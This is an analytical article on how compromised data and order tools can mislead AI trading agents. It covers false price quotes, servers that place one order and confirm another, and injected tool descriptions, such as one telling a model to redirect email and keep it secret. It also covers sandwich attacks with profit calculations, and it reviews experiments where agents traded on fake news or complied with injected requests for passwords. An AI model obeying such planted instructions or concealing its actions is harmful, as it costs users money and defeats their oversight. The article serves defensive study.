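### Why injection filters let a false number through

Prompt injection filters are often small classifiers, called detectors, that screen each tool result before the model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them. The best detector caught 82% of the injections in one set of agent tool results and all of them in another, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless results.

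Every attack in Liu's tests contained an instruction, but a false quote doesn't, so even a perfect detector should pass it. A detector that blocked quotes for their form would also block true ones. Some detectors do make similar errors. One in Liu's tests gave its highest score to the harmless message "Password updated." A trading agent behind such a detector might be unable to read any prices.

Wang and Saxena similarly argue that a filter that sees only the content of news cannot distinguish an invented report of a chief executive's arrest from a true report in the same words. Their test agent, which had a strict trading policy, changed its decision in 14% of attempts when the added text was a prompt injection and in 62% when it was fabricated information. The agent had a reason to resist an order to ignore its instructions, but not to resist the news, because those instructions told it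 to trade on news.

The remaining possible check is the model, which is unreliable. Tao and Yin altered the results of tools that agents used to analyse small data tables, but left the tables intact so that an agent could still look up the right answer. Across three agent frameworks, agents answered 92–99% of questions correctly with unaltered results and 59–67% with altered ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it to the user without a warning. A trading agent usually has less to check against than the agents in Tao and Yin's tests, because it can't look up the true price unless it has another source.

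### Unwanted trades and bad prices

Suppose the user tells the agent to buy 100 shares of XYZ if they cost less than $46. The true ask is $50.02, but the tool reports $45.02, and the agent sends a market order. The order fills at about $50.02, because the false quote doesn't change the price sellers are asking.

This is an unwanted trade at a fair price. The immediate loss is only the spread ($4 on 100 shares) and any fees, but the false quote has left the user with a position they had decided against. If XYZ falls to $45, they will be about $500 down, and if it rises, they will make an unintended profit.

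If the agent had instead placed a limit order just above the false quote, at $45.05, the order would not have filled, because nobody was selling that cheaply. A false low quote therefore makes the limit on a purchase too strict, while a false high quote makes the agent willing to pay more than the share is worth. The effects are reversed for sales, where a false low quote makes the agent willing to accept too little.

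An attacker who tries to make the agent overpay by reporting a high price may instead discourage it from buying. An agent with orders to buy below $46, for example, will do nothing if the tool reports $55. The attack works better on an agent that buys at any price, such as one that invests a fixed sum every month, or on one that has also received false news that makes $55 look cheap. It fails if the user has set a maximum price in advance, because that limit does not come from the tool.

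False prices also distort the size of an order. An agent with $50,000 to spend on a stock trading at $100 should buy 500 shares. If the tool reports a price of $50, the agent will request 1,000 shares, and a market order of that size would cost about $100,000. If the account lacks the money, the broker will reject the order unless the customer has permission to borrow. In that case, the order may go through and leave the customer with twice the intended position and a debt.

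A false price can also cause a loss by preventing a trade. If XYZ falls from $50 to $40 while the tool keeps reporting $50, an agent instructed to sell below $45 will not sell.

### How large the loss can be

For a purchase at a bad price, the loss is:

**loss = quantity × (fill price − fair price)**

The fair price is what the user would have paid at that moment with accurate information. Since a buy order cannot fill above its limit, the loss can be no more than:

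**maximum loss = quantity × (limit price − fair price)**

For a sale, the differences are reversed. The seller loses the quantity times the difference between the fair price and the lower fill price.

Take a share with a fair price of $100. A compromised tool reports $110, and the agent, which has instructions to buy 500 shares at the current price, sends an order with a limit of $110. The maximum loss is 500 × ($110 − $100), or $5,000. The actual loss depends on who is selling:

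| Shares on offer | Average fill price | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands at $100.01 | $100.01 | $5 |
| 200 at $100, then the attacker's at $110 | $106 | $3,000 |
| Only the attacker's, at $110 | $110 | $5,000 |

In a deep market, where many shares are on offer near the current price, the agent's buy order fills at the lowest available prices rather than at its high limit, so the attacker gains nothing from deceiving the agent. In a thin market, the order may buy up the cheaper shares from other sellers and then reach the attacker's offer.

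A market order has no limit price, so the formula gives no maximum. For example, according to Interactive Brokers (2024), an error at the New York Stock Exchange on 3 June 2024 caused the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares to drop within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185, and the exchange halted trading. Some of the broker's clients sent market orders during the halt, apparently hoping to buy at $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and the price reached $741,971 within 98 seconds. Some clients' orders filled at that peak, almost $120,000 above the price before the error.

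The exchanges refused to cancel the trades. Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its clients and lost about $48 million. Bloomberg Tax's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024) traced the disruption to a software update, so no attacker was involved, and the sellers who profited happened to be in the market at the time. The clients misread the price without using AI, but an agent that received the same $185 quote could have sent the same order. A limit price on the order, even one as high as $1,000, would have prevented it from being filled.

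### The same error in a blockchain swap

On a decentralized exchange such as Uniswap, a trader usually swaps one token for another with a pool rather than with an individual buyer or seller. The pool is a reserve of both tokens that other users have deposited, and its software sets the price from the amount of each token in the pool. Each swap changes those amounts and therefore the price, and the same swap moves the price more in a small pool than in a large one. The price may also change while the transaction waits for the network to process it.

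Traders protect themselves with a slippage tolerance, the largest change in price they will accept between submitting a swap and its execution. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) gives 1% as an example for a new token in a small pool and 0.05% for a large exchange of two dollar-pegged tokens. The trader's software converts the percentage into a minimum amount to receive. Uniswap's *Swaps* explains that the swap reverts if it would return less than this minimum. The transaction then fails and no tokens change hands.

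Suppose an agent wants to sell 10 units of a token worth $2,000 each, and multiplies the quoted price by the quantity to work out its minimum. With a true quote and a 1% tolerance, the minimum is:

10 × $2,000 × 0.99 = $19,800

The units are worth $20,000, so at most $200 is at risk. Now a compromised tool reports a price of $1,500:

10 × $1,500 × 0.99 = $14,850

The agent will accept as little as $14,850, which puts up to $5,150 at risk instead of $200, about 26 times as much. The tolerance is still 1%, so a user who checks that setting will see nothing wrong, and a rule that forbids tolerances above 2% will not block the swap. If the tool had reported $2,500, the minimum would have been $24,750 and the swap would have reverted, costing the user only the network fee.

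According to Uniswap's developer documentation, a trader's best defence against someone who manipulates the pool is to observe the market price from outside the blockchain, which the trader can build into the swap as a safety check. Uniswap describes the losses to people who trade ahead of such a swap as "tightly bounded". An agent gets that outside price from a tool, so a compromised tool corrupts the number that is supposed to protect the trade.

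### How the attacker collects the money

Even with a loose limit, someone has to take the other side of the trade. In the share example, the attacker does this by offering shares at $110. Cheaper offers fill first, so the attacker has to choose a share with few sellers or buy up the cheaper offers beforehand. Because the compromised tool sends the agent's quote request to the attacker's server, the attacker can return the false price when the expensive offer is ready. If the agent then decides not to buy, the attacker is left with shares that may be hard to sell.

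On a blockchain, an attacker can profit by trading ahead of the agent. Transactions usually wait in a public queue, where anyone can read them and offer a higher fee to go first. In a sandwich attack, the attacker makes one trade just before the victim's and the opposite trade just after it. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) shows that the attacker earns most when the first trade is just large enough to leave the victim with the minimum amount the victim's trade will accept.

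To see what the false quote adds, take a pool that contains 1,000 units of the token and $2 million in a dollar-pegged token. Many pools, including those of Uniswap's second version, keep the product of the two amounts constant, apart from fees. Left alone, the agent's swap would return $19,802, slightly less than $20,000 because the sale itself lowers the price. With a minimum of $14,850, the attack goes as follows, before fees:

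1. The attacker sells about 155.5 units to the pool and receives $269,190. The price falls from $2,000 to about $1,498.
2. The agent's swap executes, and the user receives $14,850 for 10 units.
3. The attacker buys back the 155.5 units for $264,238 and keeps the difference of $4,952.

A 0.3% swap fee would take about $1,600 of the attacker's gain. If the agent had used the true price and set its minimum at $19,800, the attacker could have gained only about $2 before fees, too little to make the attack worthwhile.

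Pool size matters as much as the minimum. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) found that sandwich attacks pay far more in pools with little money in them and can lose money in large ones. If the pool in the example were ten times as large, the attacker would have to trade so much to move the price that the 0.3% fees would exceed the gain. The user would then probably receive about $19,980, before the fee on their own swap, despite the false quote. In a small pool, the profit may also go to someone other than the person who falsified the price, because automated traders watch the public queue for swaps with loose minimums and any of them can exploit this one.

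An attacker can profit without trading directly with any particular agent by buying a thinly traded asset, having the tool supply false news or price history that makes it attractive, and selling as the agents' purchases push up the price. Wang and Saxena describe the reverse, in which the attacker sells a share short, betting that it will fall, and fake bad news then causes the agent to sell. In their tests, each fake item led the agent to commit about $16,000, roughly 80% of its buying power.

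This method depends on reaching many agents at once, which a popular data server could do. Agentic accounts at Robinhood hold about $1,700 on average, so if 1,000 of them spent 80% of their money on one stock, they would buy about $1.4 million of it. That would hardly move a large company's share price, but it could exceed a normal day's trading in a tiny company's shares. Each agent might buy at the market price, but the other agents' orders would have raised that price. The fair price in the loss formula is therefore the lower price the stock would have had without those orders.

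An attacker would make no money from many false prices. The 100 unwanted shares of XYZ, for example, came from ordinary sellers at an ordinary price. An attacker who wants to harm a user or discredit a broker may not care about profit, and could also make an agent buy and sell repeatedly. Each round trip in XYZ costs four cents a share, so 50 round trips with 100 shares would cost the user $200. That money would go to whichever firms and traders happened to be quoting prices.

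### Mango Markets and the difference between a moved price and a false report

Decentralized finance, which offers trading and lending through programs on a blockchain, has dealt with manipulated prices for years. These programs cannot look up prices themselves, so they rely on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data to the blockchain. The best-documented manipulation of an oracle price took place on 11 October 2022 at Mango Markets, a platform for trading and borrowing crypto.

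The US derivatives regulator CFTC (2023) alleged in a complaint that the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two anonymous accounts to build large positions whose value rose with the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets. He then rapidly bought MNGO on the three exchanges from which the platform's oracle took its price. The reported price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. Mango Markets accepted his inflated positions as collateral, and he withdrew over $110 million that other users had deposited. He later returned about $67 million.

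Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025, and prosecutors appealed that December, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. One of the judge's reasons was that the platform itself had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg had not made a false representation.

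The oracle's report was accurate in the same narrow sense. MNGO was trading at the prices it supplied because Eisenberg was paying them. He needed enough money to move the price on three exchanges, and he bought on the open market. The operator of a compromised tool needs no money to change a quote and can show the false price to one agent while everyone else sees the true one. A second price source would have done little to help Mango Markets if it drew on the same exchanges, but it can expose a compromised tool because the real market price has not moved.

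Moving the market can be cheap when hardly anyone is trading. In February 2026 an attacker took an estimated $10.2 million from YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain, by manipulating the price of a token that had not traded for 15 minutes. Halborn, a security company, found that the attacker's trade was the only one in the period over which the oracle calculated the token's average price.

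An accident at Synthetix, a platform for tokens that track the prices of other assets, more closely resembles a compromised tool. *So you want to use a price oracle*, by samczsun, recounts how one of the platform's price feeds reported the Korean won at 1,000 times its true value on 25 June 2019, though the currency itself had not moved. Other errors in the system let the false price through, and a trading bot made over $1 billion by quickly buying and selling the token that tracked the won. The bot's owner returned the money in exchange for a reward.

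Synthetix was so exposed because it traded at whatever price the feed reported. An agent that buys shares on an exchange is partly protected because competing sellers may fill its order at $100 even when its limit is $110. If the agent instead agrees to trade with a single counterparty at the quoted price, its user loses the full amount of any error in the quote.

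## How a tool executes a different trade and reports the one requested

An attacker who controls the tool that places orders can change a trade without using false prices to mislead the agent. The agent can read accurate prices and request the right trade, and the tool's server can then send the broker a different order. If the server also reports that the requested trade went through, the agent has no reason to investigate.

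### Two requests for one trade

The server places an order by turning the agent's tool call into a separate request to the broker. MCP governs only the tool call. An uncompromised server copies the symbol, side, quantity and price into the broker's format, but the protocol cannot enforce this, and the client has no access to the request the server sends.

Suppose an agent requests 10 shares of ABC, a large company, with a limit of $50. In this example XYZ is a thinly traded company at $5 a share, and the attacker owns some of its shares and has offered them for sale. The compromised server handles the request as follows:

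| | Agent's request to the server | Server's order to the broker | Server's report to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | ABC | XYZ | ABC |
| Side | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Quantity | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Price | Limit of $50 | Limit of $5 | Filled at $50 |
| Total | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The broker receives an ordinary order with a valid credential and fills it.

Some common safeguards examine only the agent's request. If the client shows the user a tool's inputs before the call, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises, the user sees an order for 10 shares of ABC and approves it. On PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, the page for Alpaca's MCP server warns that it can place real trades and advises users to review every action the model proposes. That review can catch a model's mistakes, but it doesn't catch this attack because the model proposes the correct trade.

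A preview from the same server doesn't help either, because previewing and placing an order are separate calls. The server can accurately simulate the ABC order and then buy XYZ. An approval screen from the broker is more useful because it shows the order the broker received.

### What the server can change

Glama's copy of the documentation for Alpaca's share-order tool lists inputs that include the symbol, the side, and either a number of shares or a dollar amount. A compromised server can change any of these and several other parts of the order:

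| What changes | Agent's request | Altered order | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | ABC | XYZ | The user owns a company they didn't choose |
| Side | Buy | Sell | The user loses ABC shares they already held |
| Quantity | 10 shares | 100 shares | The user spends up to $5,000 instead of $500 |
| Order type | Limit order | Market order | The order has no maximum price |
| Limit price | $50 | $60 | The user may pay up to $100 more for 10 shares |
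| Account | The agent's account | Another account the credential covers | The trade uses money the user had kept from the agent |
| Destination address (blockchain) | The user's wallet | The attacker's wallet | The user pays, and the attacker receives the tokens |

If an attacker controls the order tool, the limit on the agent's order may never reach the broker, so the loss can be as large as the credential and the account's funds permit. The limit still caps the loss if the attacker falsifies only the price.

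In the XYZ example, the user's immediate loss depends on what the shares are worth. If the fair price is $3, the user has overpaid the attacker by 100 × ($5 − $3), or $200. If the fair price is $5, the user has lost very little so far but owns shares that may be hard to sell. The attacker can create demand for XYZ without inventing news to make it attractive. If 1,000 agents each requested $500 of shares in various large companies through the same server, the server could buy $500,000 of XYZ instead, even though none of the agents had considered the company.

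A server can also do harm by dropping an order and reporting it as filled. After a dropped purchase, the user still has the $500 but misses any rise in ABC. A dropped sale can cost more if the price falls, because the user still owns the share that the server reported as sold.

Delaying an order gives the attacker time to trade first. An order for ten shares of a large company is too small to make this profitable, but a server that handles many agents' orders in a thinly traded share could hold them back while the attacker buys, then release them. A limit price still protects the user if the server passes it on, though the order may no longer fill.

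A duplicated order leaves the user with 20 shares instead of 10. The server can send the order twice, or it can buy the 10 shares, return an error, and wait for the agent to repeat its request. In the second case, the client's log will contain two genuine requests, and the duplicate will look like the agent's mistake.

### False confirmations

A false confirmation is a tool result that reports a trade that did not happen, or that happened differently. The report of 10 ABC shares at $50 is one example. A server could also report a complete fill when only half the order has filled, or a price of $50 when the user paid $52. Misreporting the price doesn't move money by itself, because the broker holds the cash, but it can hide a trade at a bad price.

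Realistic details don't make a confirmation reliable. The order number might be genuine but belong to the XYZ order, and the fill might be simulated. Alpaca's server uses paper trading (simulated trades with no real money) by default, so a user who forgets to change the setting can receive convincing reports of fills that never took place in the market, even with no attacker involved. A compromised server could deliberately use a paper account to make its confirmations more plausible.

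If the account held $1,000 before the trade, the usual checks give these results:

| Check | What it finds | Does it reveal the altered order? |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the tool result | All fields valid | No |
| Cash, according to the broker | $500 left, as expected | No |
| Orders, fills and positions, through the same server | 10 shares of ABC | No |
| Positions in the broker's own app | 100 shares of XYZ | Yes |

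The cash figure comes from the broker, but the cash check still passes because both purchases cost $500. The check would catch an attacker who spent a different amount.

Checks made through the same server are not independent evidence of what was traded. Alpaca's server has separate tools for looking up an order, listing fills, listing positions and showing the portfolio's history. An agent might call all four and receive consistent answers, but one program produces them all. *Protecting Your AI Agents from Untrusted MCP Servers* (Kaplan, 2025) describes the same risk at an imaginary financial firm, where a malicious server between the agent and the customer database changes responses to hide fraudulent transactions. Kaplan works for a company that sells protection against such servers, but the weakness follows from how the tools work.

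An agent's past experience with the server is also weak evidence, because a server could execute hundreds of orders correctly before altering one.

### How a false record affects later decisions

The agent uses its record of the account to decide what to do next. Suppose ABC rises to $60 the following day and XYZ falls to $3:

| | Agent's record | Actual account |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $500 | $500 |
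| Shares | 10 ABC, worth $600 | 100 XYZ, worth $300 |
| Total | $1,100 | $800 |

If the user has told the agent to stop trading after a 15% loss, it should stop now, because the account is down 20%. But its record shows a 10% gain, so it applies the rule correctly to false data and keeps trading. *TradeTrap* recorded a similar gap between an attacked agent's perceived portfolio value and the actual value.

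Next, the agent decides to take its profit and asks to sell 10 ABC shares. If the server forwarded this order, the broker would probably reject it because the account holds no ABC. If the account permits short selling, the broker might instead sell borrowed shares and leave the user owing 10 ABC shares. To avoid detection, the server has to drop the order and report a sale for $600.

The agent's records now show $1,100 in cash, while the broker still holds $500. If the agent tries to spend $800 on another company, the broker will either reject the order or lend the user the missing $300. The server can keep dropping orders and inventing results, but it has to simulate the whole account to keep its answers consistent. The deception fails as soon as the user opens the broker's app or tries to withdraw the $1,100. By then the attacker may have sold the XYZ shares and no longer need the deception.

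False records can also outlast the compromised tool. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) warns that malicious content in an agent's long-term memory can survive resets and continue to distort its strategy. A false fill contains no instruction, but an agent that saves "bought 10 ABC at $50" in its notes may still rely on that entry after the user has removed the server. The user therefore has to correct the agent's notes from the broker's records as well as replace the tool.

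### What each server arrangement allows

A third-party server that holds the user's broker key can do anything the key permits, whichever tool the agent calls. With Alpaca's software, this includes replacing an open order, closing every position and changing account settings. If the agent asks to buy 10 shares of ABC, a compromised server could sell the whole portfolio instead. The server could also submit the correct order and replace it before it fills. The broker's history would then show both orders, but someone who checked only the first would find nothing wrong.

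Running the server on the user's own computer removes the outside operator, but the server still holds the key and writes the order. Whoever controls its code can do anything a dishonest operator could.

When a broker runs its own MCP server, no intermediary handles the order, so an attacker could alter the ABC order there only from inside the broker's systems. At Robinhood, every order an agent places also appears in the account's activity list and the customer's trading history. The customer can compare those entries with the agent's report without using MCP. The comparison would expose a fault confined to the MCP server, but an attacker who controlled the broker's underlying records could falsify the entries too.

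The host remains between the model and the broker in every arrangement. A compromised host could change ABC to XYZ before the request leaves the user's computer, then replace XYZ with ABC in the broker's truthful report before the model reads it. A customer who connects to Robinhood through an outside service that stores the access tokens also reintroduces an intermediary.

Besides placing a bad trade, a server that signs with a wallet key can transfer the wallet's tokens directly to the attacker or sign an authorisation that gives the attacker lasting control. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes such an authorisation in the Binance theft. The attacker got Binance's largest Ethereum wallet to sign a message that made it follow the attacker's program, and a single transaction then moved about $2.53 billion of assets. Replacing the wallet's key would not have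 cancelled the authorisation.

Victims can sometimes recover part of such a loss. Constantin reported that around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Donnelly counts another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. A trader with a small wallet is unlikely to get the help that the world's largest exchange received.

### When the model requests the wrong trade

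An uncompromised order tool will buy XYZ if the model submits an order for it, and another connected tool can lead the model to do so. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of attacks on MCP and where to defend against them, uses the term "parameter poisoning" for one form of this attack, in which the agent performs the right type of operation, such as a purchase, on a target the attacker has chosen.

As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker can put an instruction in a tool's description. *MCP Guardian* (2025) paraphrases another demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which the description of a tool for adding two numbers instructed the model to redirect all outgoing email to the attacker and keep this secret. A currency converter's description could similarly instruct the model to replace ABC with XYZ in every order.

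Instructions in tool results can also manipulate an agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes an experimental server with a tool for sending feedback. The tool returned a normal acknowledgement with a reference number and the time, followed by a request for passwords and other sensitive settings, presented as company policy. Several commercial agents complied. The experiment tested data theft, and an agent might be more cautious about spending money, but an instruction to spend it would reach the model in the same way.

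A compromised tool can misdirect the model by returning a false fact, without giving it any instruction. In an experiment in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), an agent had to find out which doors an employee called Emma could open. A malicious tool gave it John's passkey instead of Emma's. The agent wrote a correct database query using that passkey, the query ran without an error, and the agent received a list of the doors John could open. In trading, a lookup tool could return XYZ as the ticker symbol for the company ABC. The model would then place a valid order for the wrong company's shares.

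*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a version of this attack that deceives the user directly. MCP servers can suggest completions for what a user is typing, and a malicious one might suggest a misspelled web address that closely resembles the real one. A suggested wallet address would be even harder to check by eye, because genuine addresses look like random characters.

If the user instructed the agent to buy 10 shares of ABC and ended up with 100 shares of XYZ, the records show which kind of attack took place:

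| Record | Order tool altered the request | Another tool misled the model |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Buy 10 ABC | Buy 10 ABC |
| Request in the client's log | Buy 10 ABC | Buy 100 XYZ |
| Broker's record | Bought 100 XYZ | Bought 100 XYZ |
| Order tool's report | Bought 10 ABC | Bought 100 XYZ |

Reconciliation, which matches the agent's requests against the broker's record, detects the altered order. It finds no discrepancy if another tool misled the model into requesting the wrong trade, because the broker did what the agent asked. Detecting that requires comparing the request with the user's instruction, which is difficult if the instruction was as vague as "$500 in a promising company", since that doesn't rule out XYZ.

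To find the cause, an investigator needs the tool descriptions and results that the model read before it placed the order. A user who sees only a log of orders could remove an uncompromised order tool and keep the converter that caused the wrong trade. The agent's summary is also unreliable, because a malicious tool description can include instructions for the model to conceal what it did.

### The Bybit theft

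In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by showing its staff one transaction and having them sign another. The money was in a cold wallet, which holds reserves an exchange doesn't need for daily withdrawals. At least three people had to sign any transfer from it, and they used Safe{Wallet}, another organisation's web application, to prepare transactions and collect the signatures.

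On 21 February, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, a study by the security company NCC Group, reconstructed what happened. The attackers had used a Safe developer's computer to change the application's code. For other customers it worked normally, but when a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the altered code did the following:

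1. It saved a copy of the transfer the signer intended to make.
2. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction and requested a signature.
3. After the signer approved, it restored the original transfer and attached the signature for the attackers' transaction.

The other signers therefore probably also saw the intended transfer on their screens. But the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with one belonging to the attackers, who used it to empty the wallet.

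The official accounts agree on where the attack began. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the wallet team's finding that the attackers used a compromised developer machine to propose a disguised transaction. Outside researchers had found no flaw in Safe's source code or smart contracts, the programs that hold the funds on the blockchain. Bybit (2025) said two forensic firms had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Each organisation had an interest in limiting its own blame, but the reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues is consistent with both accounts.

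Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, checked the web address and the destination of the transfer before approving it, according to Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise*. Both looked correct because he was on Safe's official website and the attackers controlled what it displayed.

The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys, offered a better chance of detection because some models can show the data they are about to sign, independently of the website. But Rivas and colleagues found that people could not read much of this data, and that the genuine and malicious versions looked similar. The type of operation differed from Bybit's usual transfers of ether, Ethereum's currency, but Bybit had legitimately signed an operation of the same type in January, so the difference was not a clear warning.

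Bybit's signers depended on one application both to prepare the transaction and to show them what it contained. An agent is in the same position if one server both places its orders and confirms them. As at Bybit, a compromised server can still have the correct address and a valid certificate, and it can work properly for every customer except the target.

No AI agent took part in the Bybit theft, so it does not show how often a language model would notice a suspicious confirmation. The signers' devices also received the real transaction before they approved it, whereas an agent whose server holds the broker key never receives the order that the server sends. Even a model that examined every tool result perfectly could not find the substitution if the results were consistent.

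The Bybit attackers also left signatures in Safe's records that did not match the transfer stored beside them. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's system now rejects such mismatches. An ordinary MCP tool call carries no signature from the agent for the broker to check against the order it receives, so an altered order leaves no equivalent mismatch.

An altered share order usually does less damage than the transaction Bybit's signers approved. It can waste the money in an account, but it does not give the attacker ownership of the account, and the broker may still be able to freeze it. The attacker may also have to maintain the deception for longer. At Bybit, the false display had to work only until the signers approved the transaction, but an attacker who makes agents buy XYZ may need them to keep believing they own ABC for days, until the attacker has finished selling XYZ shares.

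## Experiments that gave trading agents false information

Of the published experiments, *TradeTrap*, a December 2025 study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closest to testing a compromised data tool in a trading agent. The researchers connected the agent to a fake MCP server that reported false share prices, while the agent's order tool worked normally. Most later experiments gave agents false news or hidden instructions instead, and some of those agents had no tools. There appears to be no published test in which a server sends a broker one order and confirms a different one.

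### A false crash in Microsoft and Apple

*TradeTrap* tested two kinds of agent. A tool-calling agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, while a fixed-pipeline agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order placement. Both began with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index in a replay of market data from October 2025. The simulation charged no fees and ignored slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. The researchers used only one attack per run, so they could compare each run with an otherwise identical one that had no attack.

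The MCP attack targeted the tool-calling agent. The fake server behaved normally until a set date, then replaced prices and social media posts with invented ones:

| Date | False market data | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Microsoft falls 61% to $200, Apple falls 60% to $100 | Bought 5 Microsoft and 9 Apple shares |
| 23 October | Microsoft rises to $520.54, Apple to $258.45 | Sold all of them |
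| 24 October | Prices stay high | Did nothing, and listed 9 Apple shares it had already sold |

The percentages imply that the shares had cost about $513 and $250 before the false crash, so the rebound only returned them to roughly normal prices. The agent treated a 60% fall in the share prices of two of the world's largest companies as a discount. It sold the next day because of the apparent gains and because of speculation on X and Reddit that the recovery would not last.

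According to the paper, the agent spent 78% of its cash on 22 October, but its log shows $1,900 spent and $739 left, which is 72%. The log also records the purchases at the false prices, so the agent appears to make more than $3,000 on the rebound. In a real market, the 14 shares would have cost about $4,800, more than the agent had, and a limit order for Microsoft at $200 would not have filled. The episode is therefore evidence of how the agent makes decisions, but not of what those decisions would have cost.

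The agent's mistake on 24 October is also hard to interpret. *TradeTrap* attributes it to the agent losing track of its holdings, but the log's summary of that day's input mentions a portfolio reconciliation that indicated "partial holding retention". If the agent read that statement, it may have repeated a false record rather than forgotten a sale.

The fake-server test is a narrated three-day episode. The paper gives no table of returns for it, reports no repeated runs, and doesn't name the language model in its description of the setup. Because the trading tool was not compromised, the episode provides no evidence about altered orders.

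### False holdings

Another test in *TradeTrap* gave both agents false information about their accounts. The researchers altered the function each agent used to read its positions, while a separate file kept the true record. A compromised MCP tool that reports positions could have the same effect.

The false data always showed the tool-calling agent as owning none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. The fixed-pipeline agent kept trying to sell a holding that appeared in its data but did not exist. The simulation allowed short selling, so this agent owed more and more borrowed shares as the market rose. Its cash balance increased with each sale, but the total value of its account fell by more than half.

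| | Tool-calling, true holdings | Tool-calling, false holdings | Fixed-pipeline, true holdings | Fixed-pipeline, false holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the month | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 3.12% | 1.59% | 91.97% |
| Average size of the largest position, as a share of the account | 26% | 44% | 13% | 98% |

In *TradeTrap*, the fixed-pipeline agent and the tool-calling agent received opposite kinds of false account data, so comparing them doesn't show which design is safer. The paper concludes that fixed pipelines are highly vulnerable to such data, but a tool-calling agent that was always shown shares it didn't own might have kept selling too.

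The researchers also added invented trades to the files in which agents stored their positions. The tool-calling agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the fixed-pipeline agent went from a gain of 0.99% to a loss of 0.17%. A false trade confirmation would leave similar entries. The paper also counts false fills and cash balances as false account data, but the experiment altered only holdings, so it did not test how an agent responds to a false report of a fill.

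### Why a profit does not rule out an attack

The tool-calling agent earned more when it was given false information about its holdings because it kept buying a stock that rose. If the stock had fallen, the same purchases would have lost money. An owner who looked only at the month's return would have seen a better result than the unattacked agent's.

The concentration of the account is a better clue, but genuine news can also raise it. When the researchers gave the agent false holdings, its largest position reached 63% of the account, compared with 39% normally. When they gave it genuine news instead, its largest position reached 80% and its return rose to 11.59%. Fake news reduced the return to 5.26%, which is still a good return for one month.

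Wang and Saxena found similarly misleading profits when they replayed two months of trading in six stocks. Each simulated account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Repeated fake good news left the accounts $1,309 richer on average than accounts without it, mostly because of one stock that rose sharply, but their largest falls from a peak were 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. Repeated fake bad news left the accounts $309 poorer on average. Whether trades in the attacker's chosen direction made money depended on how the market moved.

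The number of decisions an attack changes is also a poor predictor of financial loss. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested teams of trading agents and calculated how much each changed decision affected the final value of a $100,000 account. Their most successful attack changed 97% of the decisions it targeted, but the median effect of a successful attempt was $0.

### Fake headlines in FARSIGHT

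*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (September 2026) examined the effect of false news on many agents at once. It first assessed 15 published trading-agent designs using a rating method called FARSIGHT, in which two experts applied a fixed checklist to each design's paper. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none requires the agent both to check a news item's source and to confirm the item with a second source.

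Seven of the designs have released code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited each release three times, and a separate program searched for specific features such as order submission. Outside the language model, none of the releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a set level). None can send an order to a broker either, so anyone trading with this software would have to add that feature and could add limits at the same time. The ratings of the papers matched those of the code in only 39 of 63 cases. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code has neither.

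These ratings describe research designs, so a control missing from a paper may still be present in a running product. The ratings also don't measure how an agent would respond to false news, so the study tested this separately by giving three language models a series of market snapshots. In each, the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

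DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while the other two sometimes sold after the price fell.

The researchers repeated the test with hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models always sold in response to a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two other hoaxes, the 2013 Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

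Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when the Associated Press tweet mentioned Barack Obama, as the original did, and in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". When it refused to sell on the original, it usually named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It probably recognised a famous event from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

### From one headline to a simulated crash

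The study then used the models' measured responses to simulate one hour in a market where up to 800 agents traded a single stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought when the price fell below $100. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

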